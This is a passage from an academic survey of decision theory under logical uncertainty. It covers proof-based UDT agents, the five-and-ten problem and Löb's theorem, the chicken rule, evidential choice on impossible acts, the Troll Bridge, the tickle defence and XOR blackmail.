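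This agent deduces the link between the prediction and the choice, which Dai's mathematical intuition had to supply. If the predictor ran a different program, the agent would still find the link, provided it could prove that the two programs always give the same output. This partly answers Drescher's worry that Yudkowsky had postulated the link. It won't satisfy a two-boxer, who can accept both theorems but deny that they are the right guide to action.

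One of the two theorems has a false antecedent, since the agent doesn't take two boxes. In formal logic, an "if … then" statement with a false antecedent is true whatever follows the "then", so "if my output is two boxes, the utility is a trillion" is also true. This doesn't mislead the agent, because it acts only on what it can prove. If it proved that statement, it would take both boxes and get 1,000, and the formal system would have proved something false. As long as the system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, the agent gets the utility stated in the theorem it acts on. But this guarantee covers only the act it performs, so a theorem that gives a rejected act too low a utility is never tested.

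### The five-and-ten problem

Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that such theorems could mislead the agent. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and the world program pays it the value of the bill it takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though it seems obvious that no such proof exists.

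Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If the agent can find a proof of P, it takes the $5. The first half of P is then true because the agent gets $5, and the second half is true because it doesn't take the $10. So if P is provable, P is true.

Löb's theorem, published in 1955, completes the argument that P is provable. It says that if a formal system can prove that P would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove P. The reasoning in the last paragraph uses only the code of the two programs, so the system can carry it out. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5. Decision theorists call this a spurious proof. It contains no logical error, but the agent gets $5 when it could have had $10.

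A sound system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can also prove P. This result, Löb's theorem, is surprising because the conditional seems like something the system could prove for any statement. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) outlines the usual argument, which relies on a self-referential sentence Q, defined as "if Q is provable, then P".

1. If Q is provable, the system can check the proof, and so prove that Q is provable. Combining this with Q gives a proof of P.
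2. The system can therefore prove that if Q is provable, P is provable too. We have assumed it can also prove that P would be true if it were provable. So it can prove "if Q is provable, then P".
3. But that sentence is Q, so the system has proved Q.
4. By checking this proof, the system proves that Q is provable, and P follows.

An agent can also benefit from a proof that makes its own conclusion true. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When FairBot plays against itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, but by Löb's theorem the two copies always cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives the same result for a similar program that only considers proofs up to a fixed length. If the limit is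 high enough, each copy finds the proof it needs. Löb's theorem can therefore affect programs with finite searches, so the five-and-ten problem isn't limited to agents with infinite computing power.

### Shorter proofs and added uncertainty

Looking at short proofs first is a partial remedy. It works in the simplest five-and-ten problem, where "if I take the $10, I get $10" follows almost immediately from the world's code. But Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, describes a world that runs a long calculation before it pays the $10. The spurious proof may well be shorter there, because it can ignore the calculation, since the agent never takes the $10, whereas a genuine proof must follow the calculation to its end. If the calculation ended in a payment of nothing, taking the $5 would be correct, but the agent might still take it because of a spurious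 proof.

A reader of Slepnev's work suggested treating a theorem "if A, then B" as spurious when the easiest way to prove it is to refute A or to prove B on its own. Slepnev replied that he could defeat any such test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer. Proof length depends on how the system is set up, and it is hard to see why that should determine which act is best.

Another suggestion is to make the agent slightly unsure of what it will do, for example because its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant answer that an agent who is 95% sure of being in a five-and-ten problem can still have the usual trouble within that 95%. In a prisoner's dilemma between copies of the agent, giving each copy a small chance of acting at random works as intended only if their random acts match, which Slepnev considered unrealistic.

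### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov proposed a different repair, which Slepnev (2011) set out in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent now has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. By asking about a program that searches for a certain proof, the agent learns whether the proof exists, however long it is. The new algorithm has three steps:

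1. For each act, ask whether the formal system proves that the agent will not perform it. If so, perform that act at once.
2. Otherwise, find for each act a utility *u* such that the system proves "if I perform this act, the utility is *u*". If there is no such theorem for some act, give up.
3. Perform the act with the highest utility.

Slepnev and Nesov call the first step "playing chicken with the universe". In the five-and-ten problem, the system proves from the world's code that taking the $10 leads to $10. If it also proved that taking the $10 leads to nothing, it would also prove that the agent does not take the $10. But the first step would then make the agent take it, and the system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system can't do this, so the spurious theorem has no proof and the agent takes the $10.

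The oracle removes the limit on proof length, which Slepnev disliked because nothing in the world program determines its value, but no computer can run the algorithm. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) adds that the algorithm also fails when utilities can be any real numbers, because the third step assumes that the agent can always tell which of two utilities is larger.

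The first step has drawbacks too. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, objects that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, since it is built so that its formal system can't prove what it will do. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. The natural equivalent is to immediately perform any act with probability zero, but in one framework this might only raise the act's probability to something infinitely small.

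Benson-Tilsen nevertheless shows that the chicken rule, or something equivalent, is hard to avoid. Consider an agent with an oracle but no chicken rule, which tests possible utilities for each act in a fixed order and keeps the first one it can prove. Suppose it tests $5 first for the $5 bill and $0 first for the $10 bill. If the system proved that the agent won't take the $10, it would also prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing". The agent would then assign $0 to taking the $10, and take the $5. A proof that the agent won't take the $10 would therefore make that statement true, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. If the agent instead tests $10 first for the $10 bill, it proves that taking the bill yields $10, and takes it.

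When the agent knows only the possible acts and utilities, the only order that guarantees the best act is to test every act for the highest possible utility first. This is another form of playing chicken. Any act that the agent provably won't perform now appears to have the highest possible utility, so the agent would perform it or another act that falsely appears just as good, and the system would again have proved a falsehood.

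*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an algorithm with this order built in. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst, searches for a proof that some act leads to each one, and performs the first act for which it finds a proof. Suppose an agent using this algorithm plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, with a payoff of 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The agent finds no proof that either act leads to 3, because the copies always act alike. It then proves that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates.

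A later version, modal UDT, uses the same search but describes the agent and the world in provability logic, a logic for reasoning about what a formal system can prove. An ordinary program can work out which statements of this logic are true, so we can calculate without an oracle what the agent does in any problem that the logic can express.

### Whether the primitive has gone

For a fully specified toy problem, these agents meet the standard of a complete procedure, which Dai's original algorithm did not. Given the two programs and a formal system, the agent needs no separate probabilities, but someone still has to write the world program. If the predictor runs the agent's code and a random device then reverses the prediction 1% of the time, the world program can return the average payoff over both cases. The agent will then prove the same expected payoffs that an evidential agent calculates,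 and take one box. The programmer supplies the 1%, so the prior has moved from the agent's beliefs into the description of the problem. If the predictor relies on psychology instead of running the agent's code, nobody knows how to write the world program.

The agent also needs a theorem for every act, and in many problems there isn't one. Slepnev had no good solution for the prisoner's dilemma between two different programs, or between players with different payoffs. One reader suggested treating an act's utility as zero when the agent can't prove its value. Slepnev agreed that such an agent would run, but was uncomfortable calling its choices optimal. The zero would also be a new primitive, and a worse one than most priors.

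The choice of formal system can matter as much as the choice of prior. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that chooses between two acts. Act 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while act 2 always yields 5. The agent performs act 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so leads to 10. Such a proof would let Peano arithmetic prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent. So the agent performs act 2 and gets 5, although nearly every mathematician would expect act 1 to yield 10.

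Worse, Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent performs act 1, it gets 0". The agent would perform act 1 only if Peano arithmetic proved that this leads to 10. That could happen only if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, in which case the agent would get 0. The chicken rule doesn't exclude this theorem, because Peano arithmetic can't prove that the agent won't perform act 1. If the agent used Peano arithmetic plus an axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent, it would perform act 1 and get 10. But its designer would need a reason to trust the extra axiom, and this stronger system can't prove its own consistency either.

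Proof search is also a poor guide to what other agents should do. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that could choose High, Medium or Low, for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but whose program always returns Low. One can prove that this agent doesn't choose Medium, and therefore also that "if it chooses Medium, it gets 3". If their proof-search algorithm considers Medium before High, it wrongly identifies Medium as the agent's best act. The algorithm avoids this mistake about its own acts only because it would perform any act that looked so good.

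This protection disappears if we replace proofs with probabilities, as a reader of Slepnev's first article noticed. Suppose act 1 pays 1,000 and act 2 pays 5. A mathematical intuition might give a probability of 99% to "if I perform act 1, I get 1" and to "if I perform act 2, I get 5". The agent then performs act 2 and gets 5, which makes both statements true, the first because its antecedent is false. So a mathematical intuition can be highly accurate and still lead the agent to the worse act, and penalizing it for giving probability to false statements doesn't rule this out.

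## Evidential choice under logical uncertainty

An evidential agent need not mistake an unlikely act for a bad one, because it uses the conditional probability P(o | a) instead of the probability of an "if … then" statement. Suppose the agent assigns a 1% probability to performing act 1, and gets 1,000 whenever it does. "If I perform act 1, I get 1" is then 99% likely to be true, because it counts as true whenever the agent doesn't perform act 1, but the probability of getting 1 given act 1 is zero. An evidential agent would value act 1 at 1,000 and perform it.

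This works only while the agent has some credence in act 1. If the agent is logically omniscient and knows its own program and input, it is certain which act the program returns, and every other act has probability zero. For a program that takes one box in Newcomb's problem,

P(million | two boxes) = P(million and two boxes) / P(two boxes) = 0 / 0

which is undefined. The agent can't compare the two acts without this number, so it can't use EDT to arrive at the choice it is already certain of.

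An agent that isn't omniscient avoids dividing by zero, but it must then get P(o | a) from its credences about mathematics, and no known method determines what those should be for a single decision. Suppose an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill uses a logical inductor's prices. "I take the $10" costs 0.1 cents, and "I take the $10 and receive $10" costs 0.02 cents, so the conditional probability of receiving $10 is 20%. If the agent would otherwise receive nothing, taking the $10 is worth $2, so it takes the $5. Had the second price also been 0.1 cents, taking the $10 would have been worth $10. A price difference of 0.08 cents therefore changes the decision, and the criterion for logical induction permits much larger errors on any one day.

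EDT either gives no answer or faces the unsolved problem of logical uncertainty. A participant in a LessWrong discussion raised the first difficulty by asking whether EDT is "underspecified". Someone had described EDT as a procedure: assume that I saw myself doing X, update on this, and record the expected utility. The participant replied that this definition is circular, because the result of the update depends on which acts EDT chooses. An agent that knows it follows EDT and knows what EDT chooses would, when evaluating any other act, be updating on something it knows to be impossible.

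The other side answered that "I saw myself doing X" is a weaker assumption than "EDT recommends X". But if an agent is certain that it follows EDT and sees its own acts correctly, the first implies the second. If the agent allows for faults in its hardware or eyesight, the implication no longer holds, but the conditional probability then describes what happens when something has gone wrong. For example, an agent that would take the $10 only if its arm malfunctioned might expect to drop the bill.

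The participant also wondered whether EDT should search for a fixed point, a set of beliefs that leads to the choice it predicts. But there may be several fixed points, as in Kosoy's game with three buttons. In the choice between the two bills, an agent is also at a fixed point if it is certain it will take the $5 and expects nothing from the $10. EDT would need a further rule to exclude such beliefs.

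### Ways to condition on the impossible

Some philosophers think the ratio formula is the wrong definition of conditional probability. If someone picks a point at random from a line segment, the exact midpoint has probability zero, but it still makes sense to ask what would follow if the point were the midpoint. Alan Hájek argues from such cases that conditional probability should be primitive. Karl Popper had already written axioms that start from P(o | a) and allow it to have a value when P(a) is zero.

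Giving two-boxing a tiny positive probability defines an evidential agent's probabilities conditional on two-boxing, but doesn't explain their values. Suppose the agent assigns probability 3ε to taking two boxes and finding the million, and ε to taking two boxes and finding the opaque box empty, where ε is a tiny positive number. The probability of the million given two-boxing is then 75%. Swapping the two figures makes it 25%. As ε shrinks to zero, the probability of two-boxing goes to zero under both assignments, and the agent's unconditional credences don't determine which assignment to use.

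The mathematical case is harder than the point on the line. If the agent treats arithmetic as logically necessary, supposing an output that its program doesn't return means supposing a contradiction. Under Popper's axioms, every statement has probability 1 given a contradiction, so "I get the million" and "I get nothing" would both be certain. If the agent doesn't treat arithmetic as necessary, it can suppose the impossible output, but it must give up some of its beliefs about arithmetic or about its own code, and the axioms don't determine which.

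Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn proposed that a deliberating agent should have no credences about her own present choice. Spohn argued that if someone offers me a prize for raising my hand, I can accept at almost any odds and then raise it, so the odds I accept show what I want rather than what I expect. Levi held that an agent who predicts her choice no longer treats the alternatives as open to her. On this view P(two boxes) has no value, so the objection that it is zero does not apply.

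But the ratio formula needs P(a) too, so a defender of this view must again take P(o | a) as primitive. EDT would also lose an advantage over UDT, since its conditional probabilities would no longer have to be consistent with a credence about the act. And a logically omniscient agent can't decline to have a credence about a theorem. If the agent knows that the predictor runs a copy of the agent's program, then having no credence about its own output means having none about the prediction or the contents of the opaque box, which are the facts it needs to reason about.

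Defenders of EDT have taken the problem seriously. Paul Christiano published a general argument for EDT in 2018, and Jessica Taylor pointed out that it didn't deal with acts of probability zero. In a sequel, *EDT vs CDT 2: Conditioning on the impossible* (2018), Christiano conceded that he had omitted "one important argument in favor of CDT".

Taylor's own proposal is to define the missing probabilities as a limit. She considers a series of agents that take each act by accident with smaller and smaller probability, and uses the value that P(o | a) approaches. In the choice between the two bills, every agent in the series that accidentally takes the $10 receives $10, so taking the $10 is worth $10 in the limit. This is the right answer, and an agent that has no accidents can use it. Taylor notes that although the limit guarantees that the conditional probabilities exist, if the act also affects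 what other agents do, those agents may behave absurdly in the vanishingly rare cases that determine the limit.

### Random exploration

A simpler remedy is for the agent to follow its usual rule most of the time but occasionally pick an act at random. No act then has probability zero, and an agent that faces the same problem repeatedly can observe what each act leads to. Researchers who train programs by trial and error routinely use this method.

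In Newcomb's problem, however, exploring may teach the agent about exploration and not about choice. Suppose it explores in 1% of rounds by tossing a coin that the predictor can't foresee, so the predictor forecasts whatever the agent normally does. There are two possible records:

| | Result of taking one box | Result of taking two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent normally takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 (exploring) |
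| Agent normally takes two boxes | $0 (exploring) | $1,000 |

Each row favours taking two boxes by $1,000, which is CDT's answer. Because the agent chose at random, its history works as an experiment that measures what the act causes. If the predictor could also foresee the coin, both rows would favour taking one box. What the agent learns from exploring therefore depends on whether the predictor can foresee random acts as it does deliberate ones.

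There are also problems in which an act has probability zero even though the agent explores. *CDT=EDT=UDT*, whose author has since abandoned its main proposal but stands by most of its observations, considers a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor. Omega simulates the agent facing a small box with $100 and a large one with $1,000. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, Omega gives the real agent the same two full boxes. Otherwise it leaves the real agent's large box empty. Because the simulation includes the agent's exploration, a real agent that sees $1,000 in the large box is certain to leave the small one, however often it explores.

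Some agents explore by refusing any act they are nearly certain to perform. If such an agent saw that both boxes were full, it would become certain that it would take only the large one, and so it would take both. Omega foresees this and leaves the large box empty. If the agent instead explores at random and gets its credences from a logical inductor, it can believe anything about the result of taking both full boxes, because it never actually sees that result. A designer could make the agent take one box by including a wealthy trader that bets the result would be disastrous, or make it take both by including one that bets the result would be wonderful.

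Exploration can also be reckless. Abram Demski imagines doors of a particular shade of red that might conceal monsters able to destroy the universe. An agent that explores will eventually open one of these doors. In the choice between two bills, it seems that anyone could find the right answer by thinking, so it would be odd if a theory of rational choice required an agent to explore first.

### The Troll Bridge

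Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a problem in which these precautions seem to make an evidential agent choose badly. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll underneath. Crossing safely has a utility of 10, and wading through the stream instead has a utility of 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", the troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.

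The agent in the probabilistic version is logically omniscient and follows a form of the chicken rule. If its credence that it crosses is zero, it crosses, and if its credence that it stays off the bridge is zero, it stays off. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher conditional expected utility, and stays off if the two utilities are equal. These rules ensure that the agent never has to condition on an act to which it gives zero credence when it applies EDT's formula. The troll considers only the first rule a dumb reason to cross.

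Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10". The agent's logic can follow this argument:

1. Suppose that the logic proves C. The agent is certain of whatever its logic proves, so unless its credence in crossing is zero, it gives crossing an expected utility of −10. This is worse than 0.
2. Suppose that the agent crosses anyway. It can only have done so because its credence in crossing was zero.
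3. The troll punishes crossing for that reason, so the utility is −10.
4. So if the logic proves C, C is true. By Löb's theorem, the logic therefore proves C.
5. The agent is now certain that crossing leads to −10, and wades through the stream.

(The order matters. A reader noticed that the article's proof for an agent that searches for proofs applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses, which isn't valid in general. Here the theorem comes in only after that supposition has been dropped.)

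If the agent's logic is consistent, the first rule never applies, so an agent that crossed because it expected to reach the other side would have been safe. The agent can't be sure that its logic is consistent, so some caution would be reasonable. With a 99% credence that the bridge will hold, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8. But the agent is certain of the explosion given that it crosses, because it crosses only in possibilities where its reasoning has failed. It would therefore give up a likely payoff of 10 even if the explosion's payoff were only −0.000001.

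Demski calls the problem "the real smoking lesion" because crossing is a sign of faulty logic, just as smoking is a sign of the gene in the standard smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute EDT's failures in general to its use of conditionals as counterfactuals, and the troll case clearly illustrates their criticism.

Changing the details doesn't help much. If the agent crosses in a tie, the troll can punish crossing in a tie. If the agent explores, the troll can punish exploring, and a similar proof works. Demski says that an exploring agent with a logical inductor might cross for a long time, earning 10 every time, until it notices the proof and never deliberately crosses again. He doesn't give a proof, and another researcher doubted the claim, asking what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money strongly favoured crossing. The reply was that if prices jump to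 certainty as soon as the proof appears, even that trader loses its influence.

People who reject the conclusion disagree about which assumption to give up:

- **That crossing is right.** One reader defended an agent that crosses only if it can prove that crossing is good. Such a proof would show that its logic is consistent, which a consistent logic can't prove about itself, so the agent is right to expect an explosion. Demski largely accepts this for an agent that acts only on proofs. He doesn't accept it for one that can take a calculated risk.
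- **That the agent is certain of what its logic proves.** Another reader pointed out that a limited agent may not have found the proof mentioned in step 1, so it could cross on the strength of a good heuristic. Demski answers that versions of Löb's theorem exist for limited searches, though they need extra assumptions about how the search works.
- **That the agent finishes its reasoning.** A third reader would let the agent stop thinking, or erase its recent thoughts, when it notices that a line of thought is doing harm. The proof is short, however, and an agent that stops early enough to miss it may stop before its other beliefs are any good. It also needs a rule for when to stop, which EDT doesn't contain.
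- **The chicken rule.** Without it, the agent is exposed again to the spurious proofs that make it take $5 instead of $10.

Demski would drop the assumption that the agent must calculate its expectations for an act by conditioning on it, and would instead have the agent learn counterfactual expectations from experience. After crossing many similar bridges, the agent would expect to cross safely, and it would keep this expectation even when it supposed that its logic had proved C. Step 1 would then fail, so the proof would not exist, and the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations would agree. This seems the most promising solution, but Demski hasn't constructed such an agent. It also adds counterfactual expectations to EDT as a second primitive, and EDT was meant to do without primitives of that kind.

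Demski illustrates the flaw in the agent's reasoning with a chess player who sees that she can put her queen in danger and force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves, so she should not make the move. After an exchange with a reader, Demski conceded that this reasoning can be sensible if she has independent grounds for thinking the move is a sign of poor play. It is circular if her only reason for thinking the move is bad is that whoever makes it must be bad at chess. The agent at the bridge seems to be reasoning in this circular way, since its only reason to distrust crossing is the proof that relies on its distrust.

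### What a choice reveals about other computations

Conditioning on one's own act has a more attractive side. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a program R, which resembles the agent's program S but isn't a copy. The agent can read both programs but can't work out in advance what either will do. Its credences about the two outputs might be:

| | R returns "one box" | R returns "two boxes" |
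|---|---|---|
| S returns "one box" | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| S returns "two boxes" | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Given that S returns "one box", R returns the same with probability 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. Taking one box is therefore worth $900,000 and taking two is worth $101,000. The agent has learned something about a different calculation from its own choice, although it has learned nothing about the physical world. An evidential agent whose credences cover mathematics can do this without any addition to its decision rule. It also has an answer to Drescher's question of how similar two programs must be, because it needs only a degree of correlation, not a sharp cutoff.

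EDT's answer is only as reliable as the credences in the table. If every entry were 0.25, the agent would take both boxes, and EDT provides no way to determine which set of credences is right. A causal theorist would also ask whether the correlation is a reason to act, as with any other correlation.

Dai described his own theory in these terms soon after Yudkowsky outlined TDT. He called Yudkowsky's version "causal" and said that his own could be described as "evidential". It evaluates a strategy T, which maps every possible input to an output, as follows:

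1. Add "S is logically equivalent to T" to the axioms provisionally.
2. Recompute the probabilities of all the mathematical statements that matter, such as what other programs output.
3. Calculate the expected utility with these probabilities.
4. Remove the axiom and repeat the process for the next strategy.

If the predictor runs S itself, adding "S is equivalent to the strategy of taking one box" makes it certain that the predictor's run also returns one box, so the strategy is worth $1,000,000. This method doesn't require causal arrows between the two runs. Dai thought it simpler than the causal version and asked what advantage the causal version had, admitting that he knew little of Pearl's work.

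This says more about the mathematical intuition than *Towards a New Decision Theory* did, because it connects the probabilities for different outputs to a single body of mathematical belief. But the provisional axiom is false for every strategy that S doesn't implement. If the agent can refute it, the enlarged set of axioms is inconsistent and proves every statement, so step 2 could produce any probabilities. The procedure therefore works only if the agent knows too little to refute the axiom but can still recompute its credences sensibly. *Troll Bridge* makes the connection with EDT explicit by pointing out that agents that add an act to their knowledge and see what follows are treating acts as if they were observations.

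One answer to Dai's question was that a causal theory can recognise when a correlation runs the wrong way. A careful pedestrian crosses only when the road is clear, so her crossing is excellent evidence that no car is coming. But she would be wrong to step into traffic to make the road clear. An evidentialist can reply that once she has seen the cars, her crossing is no evidence of a clear road.

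### The tickle defence

That reply is an instance of Eells's tickle defence. In the smoking case, suppose that half the population has the gene, and that 90% of people with it, but only 10% of those without it, feel a craving to smoke. An agent who notices a craving should have a credence of 0.9 that she has the gene. Her choice gives her no further evidence about the gene, so on the earlier figures her probability of cancer is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 whether or not she smokes. With the earlier utilities, smoking is worth −7.2 and abstaining −8.2, so she smokes, as CDT recommends.

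A contributor to LessWrong extended the argument to mathematics. EDT becomes "logical EDT" when the agent's credences cover mathematical facts, and CDT becomes "logical CDT" when it lets some mathematical facts depend on others, as when a prediction depends on the output of the agent's program. The contributor asked whether EDT, logical EDT and logical CDT ever disagree once we apply the tickle defence. EDT and logical EDT seem hard to separate, because there is no reason for a program that learns to predict from past decisions to sort what it learns into facts about the world and facts about mathematics. A designer would have to deliberately build an agent that ignored mathematical facts.

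To separate logical EDT from logical CDT, the contributor looked for a mathematical fact that influences both the agent's choice and something unrelated. In the attempted example, a law of physics affects both how much people like chewing gum and how many planets there are, and the unknown mathematical fact is the law's weight in the Solomonoff prior. A lover of planets might then chew gum as a sign that there are many. But the law affects chewing only through the impulses that evolution produced, so an agent who already knows her impulses learns nothing about planets from giving in to them. If some of her behaviour remains impulsive after she has thought about it, the contributor would have her treat the conclusion of her reasoning as her choice and the impulse as something that happens to her.

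This defence works better the more the agent knows about the causes of her choice, but an agent who knows all of them can predict her choice. The acts she rejects then have probability zero, and EDT's probabilities conditional on those acts are undefined again. So for the defence to work, she must know enough to remove every misleading correlation without knowing what she will do. *Operationalizing FDT* questions whether EDT is specified well enough to determine whether an EDT agent smokes, since the answer may depend on whether the agent knows its own algorithm and which part of the algorithm it identifies with.

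Demski argues more formally that EDT and CDT agree. He assumes that both use the same graph, that every act has a probability above zero, that the agent knows its probability of choosing each act, and that only these probabilities influence the act. Given those probabilities, the act carries no further information about its causes, so conditioning on the act and intervening on it give the same result. By "CDT" he means any theory with counterfactuals, including ones in which an agent controls what its exact copies do.

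The argument depends mostly on the last assumption. If Newcomb's predictor forecasts only from the agent's probabilities of choosing each act, both theories recommend taking two boxes, because the act gives the agent no further evidence about the prediction. If the predictor foresees the act itself, something besides those probabilities links the act to the prediction. Demski would then redraw the graph so that the prediction depends on the act, which makes both theories recommend taking one box. Many causal theorists would refuse to redraw it.

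Demski (2018) also argues from learning. *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* describes a game in which the agent picks heads or tails and an opponent, who sees the choice, always makes it lose. One kind of causal agent learns to expect 1/2 from each option, although it gets 0 every time. It would turn down a sure 1/4 to keep playing. An evential agent expects 0 from playing and takes the 1/4. Demski concludes that experience should be able to correct an agent's counterfactuals, which brings them into line with its conditional probabilities.

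Demski acknowledges the main limit of this argument, which is that experience corrects only beliefs about acts the agent keeps performing. If an agent never performs an act, nobody can show that it was wrong about what would have happened. EDT and CDT agents may therefore settle on different acts, even if each correctly predicts the results of what it does.

### Logical XOR blackmail

His example is XOR blackmail. A trustworthy predictor knows whether your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. It sends you a letter demanding $1,000 only if either you have termites or you will pay on receiving the letter, but not both (hence "XOR"). Once the letter has arrived, paying is conclusive evidence that there are no termites, so an evidential agent pays. A causal agent refuses, because paying won't remove termites.

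Suppose 10 of 1,000 houses have termites. If all the owners are disposed to pay, the 990 owners whose houses don't have termites get the letter and lose $1,000 each. If they are all disposed to refuse, only the 10 owners whose houses have termites get it, and nobody pays. The number of infested houses is the same in both cases. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) lists this problem and the smoking case among those in which FDT outperforms EDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues that EDT and CDT both face fatal counterexamples.

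Demski doesn't count the letter against his claim that the two theories agree. He thinks the predictor has to run a copy of the agent with a letter that may be false, so the agent should either doubt its senses or choose its response as if it hadn't yet seen the letter. *Operationalizing FDT* offers a version without a letter to doubt. Early in life, before you have thought about decision theory, you find a proof that you will either die soon or burn $10, but not both, and you have to decide whether to burn the money. Burning it has no influence on your death, even in the broad sense in which your program's output influences a prediction.

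Given the proof, the probability that you die soon is 0 if you burn the money and 1 if you don't. Logical EDT therefore recommends burning it if you value your life at more than $10. Under logical CDT, the probability of death is the same either way, so burning the money only loses you $10.

The tickle defence doesn't make logical EDT agree with logical CDT here. The defence removes a correlation by conditioning on the thoughts and feelings that produce it. But the proof rules out "I burn the money and die soon" whatever you are thinking, so the probability of death given burning is still zero if burning has nonzero probability. If knowing your own thoughts makes you certain that you won't burn the money, logical EDT can't condition on burning it and makes no recommendation.

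Someone who claims that the two theories coincide could deny that the situation is possible. *Operationalizing FDT* says it is hard to see how anyone would deduce such a statement about an act and a death that were truly unconnected. The proof might go through your own program, showing either that you will die and won't burn the money, or that you will live and will burn it. It would then resemble the letter, since people who burn the money could find such a proof only if they were going to live. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but the two theories would still give different advice to anyone who had seen only the proof's conclusion. The article adds that one might not want the right answer to depend on whether a conceivable case turns out to be logically impossible.

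If the case is possible, logical EDT alone can't justify refusing to burn the money. You could argue that burning it doesn't cause you to live, which requires an account of causation among mathematical facts. Or you could argue that you would have committed to refusing before you found the proof, and that finding it shouldn't change your mind.

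## Causal choice under logical uncertainty

A causal agent might hope to leave mathematics out of her deliberation, because nothing she does can cause a mathematical fact. But if a program makes her choices, ignoring mathematics seems to leave her with no choice at all:

1. An agent's acts do not cause mathematical facts.
2. CDT holds fixed whatever her acts do not cause.
3. What her decision algorithm returns on a given input is a mathematical fact.
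4. Her act is whatever her algorithm returns.
5. So CDT holds her own act fixed, and she has no alternatives to compare.

The difficulty also appears in the usual calculation for Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the predictor runs a perfect copy of the agent's program, S, and that the agent treats S's output as one of the facts she can't influence:

| | S returns "one box" | S returns "two boxes" |
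|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column. But an agent gets $0 or $1,001,000 only if it runs S and then does something other than what S returns. Without these two cases, the only outcomes left are $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the causal argument for two-boxing fails.

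### Whether an agent is an algorithm

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, but the second is too strong as it stands. If I take one box, it becomes true that somebody has taken one box. My act doesn't cause that fact, because the fact consists in my act, but no causal theorist would hold it fixed. So CDT must let some facts vary with the act even though the act doesn't cause them. A causal theorist could include the output of her algorithm among these facts, but then the output of the predictor's copy would vary too, and she would take one box.

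Most causal theorists would prefer to reply that an agent is a physical thing, not an algorithm. A calculator that has been dropped may display the wrong sum without any change in arithmetic. Similarly, it is a mathematical fact that S returns "two boxes", but not that this person runs S. If she had taken one box, she would have been running a different program.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that CDT changes the act while holding the agent's decision function fixed. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator, asked for 6,288 + 1,048, displays 3,159 although the sum is still 7,336. Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, questions whether CDT does this. When he considers what would happen if an agent took one box, he imagines that the agent's decision function returns "one box", which is possible. He adds that the theories of Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms don't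 evaluate ordinary acts by supposing impossible things.

This answers the argument as a proof that CDT is inconsistent. But the agent must still suppose that her own program is different while the predictor's copy stays the same, even if she is certain the two are identical. *Operationalizing FDT* gives an example where this seems especially odd. Someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances, and each copy can press a button. If at least two copies press it, the agent gets $1,000, and if exactly one does, the agent loses $1. A causal agent that expects the other copies not to press won't press either, because it would expect to lose $1. It therefore gives up $1,000 to avoid a penalty that identical copies can never incur. *Operationalizing FDT* concedes that FDT also considers impossible situations, and claims only that FDT does so more reasonably.

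### Betting on the laws of nature

Determinism raises a similar problem for agents who aren't programs. If the laws of nature and the distant past together determine what I do, and I can't affect either, then holding both fixed leaves only one possible act. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, based a decision problem on this. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren, 2021) sets it out in detail.

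A scientist has to end a paper by endorsing or denying L, a deterministic system of laws. She cares only about being right, and after many experiments her credence in L is, say, 0.99. Obviously she should endorse L. But Gibbard and Harper's formula tells her to compare the probabilities of "if I endorsed L, I would be right" and "if I denied L, I would be right". On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the nearest world where she acts differently has the same past as ours until just before the act, when a small miracle breaks our laws. There are two cases in which endorsing L would be right:

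- She does endorse L, and L is true. In the nearest world where she denies L, a miracle has occurred, so L is false there. Denying it would therefore also be right.
- She denies L, but would have been right to endorse it. L must then be false in the actual world, because if it were true, she could have endorsed it only through a miracle that made it false. So she is right to deny it.

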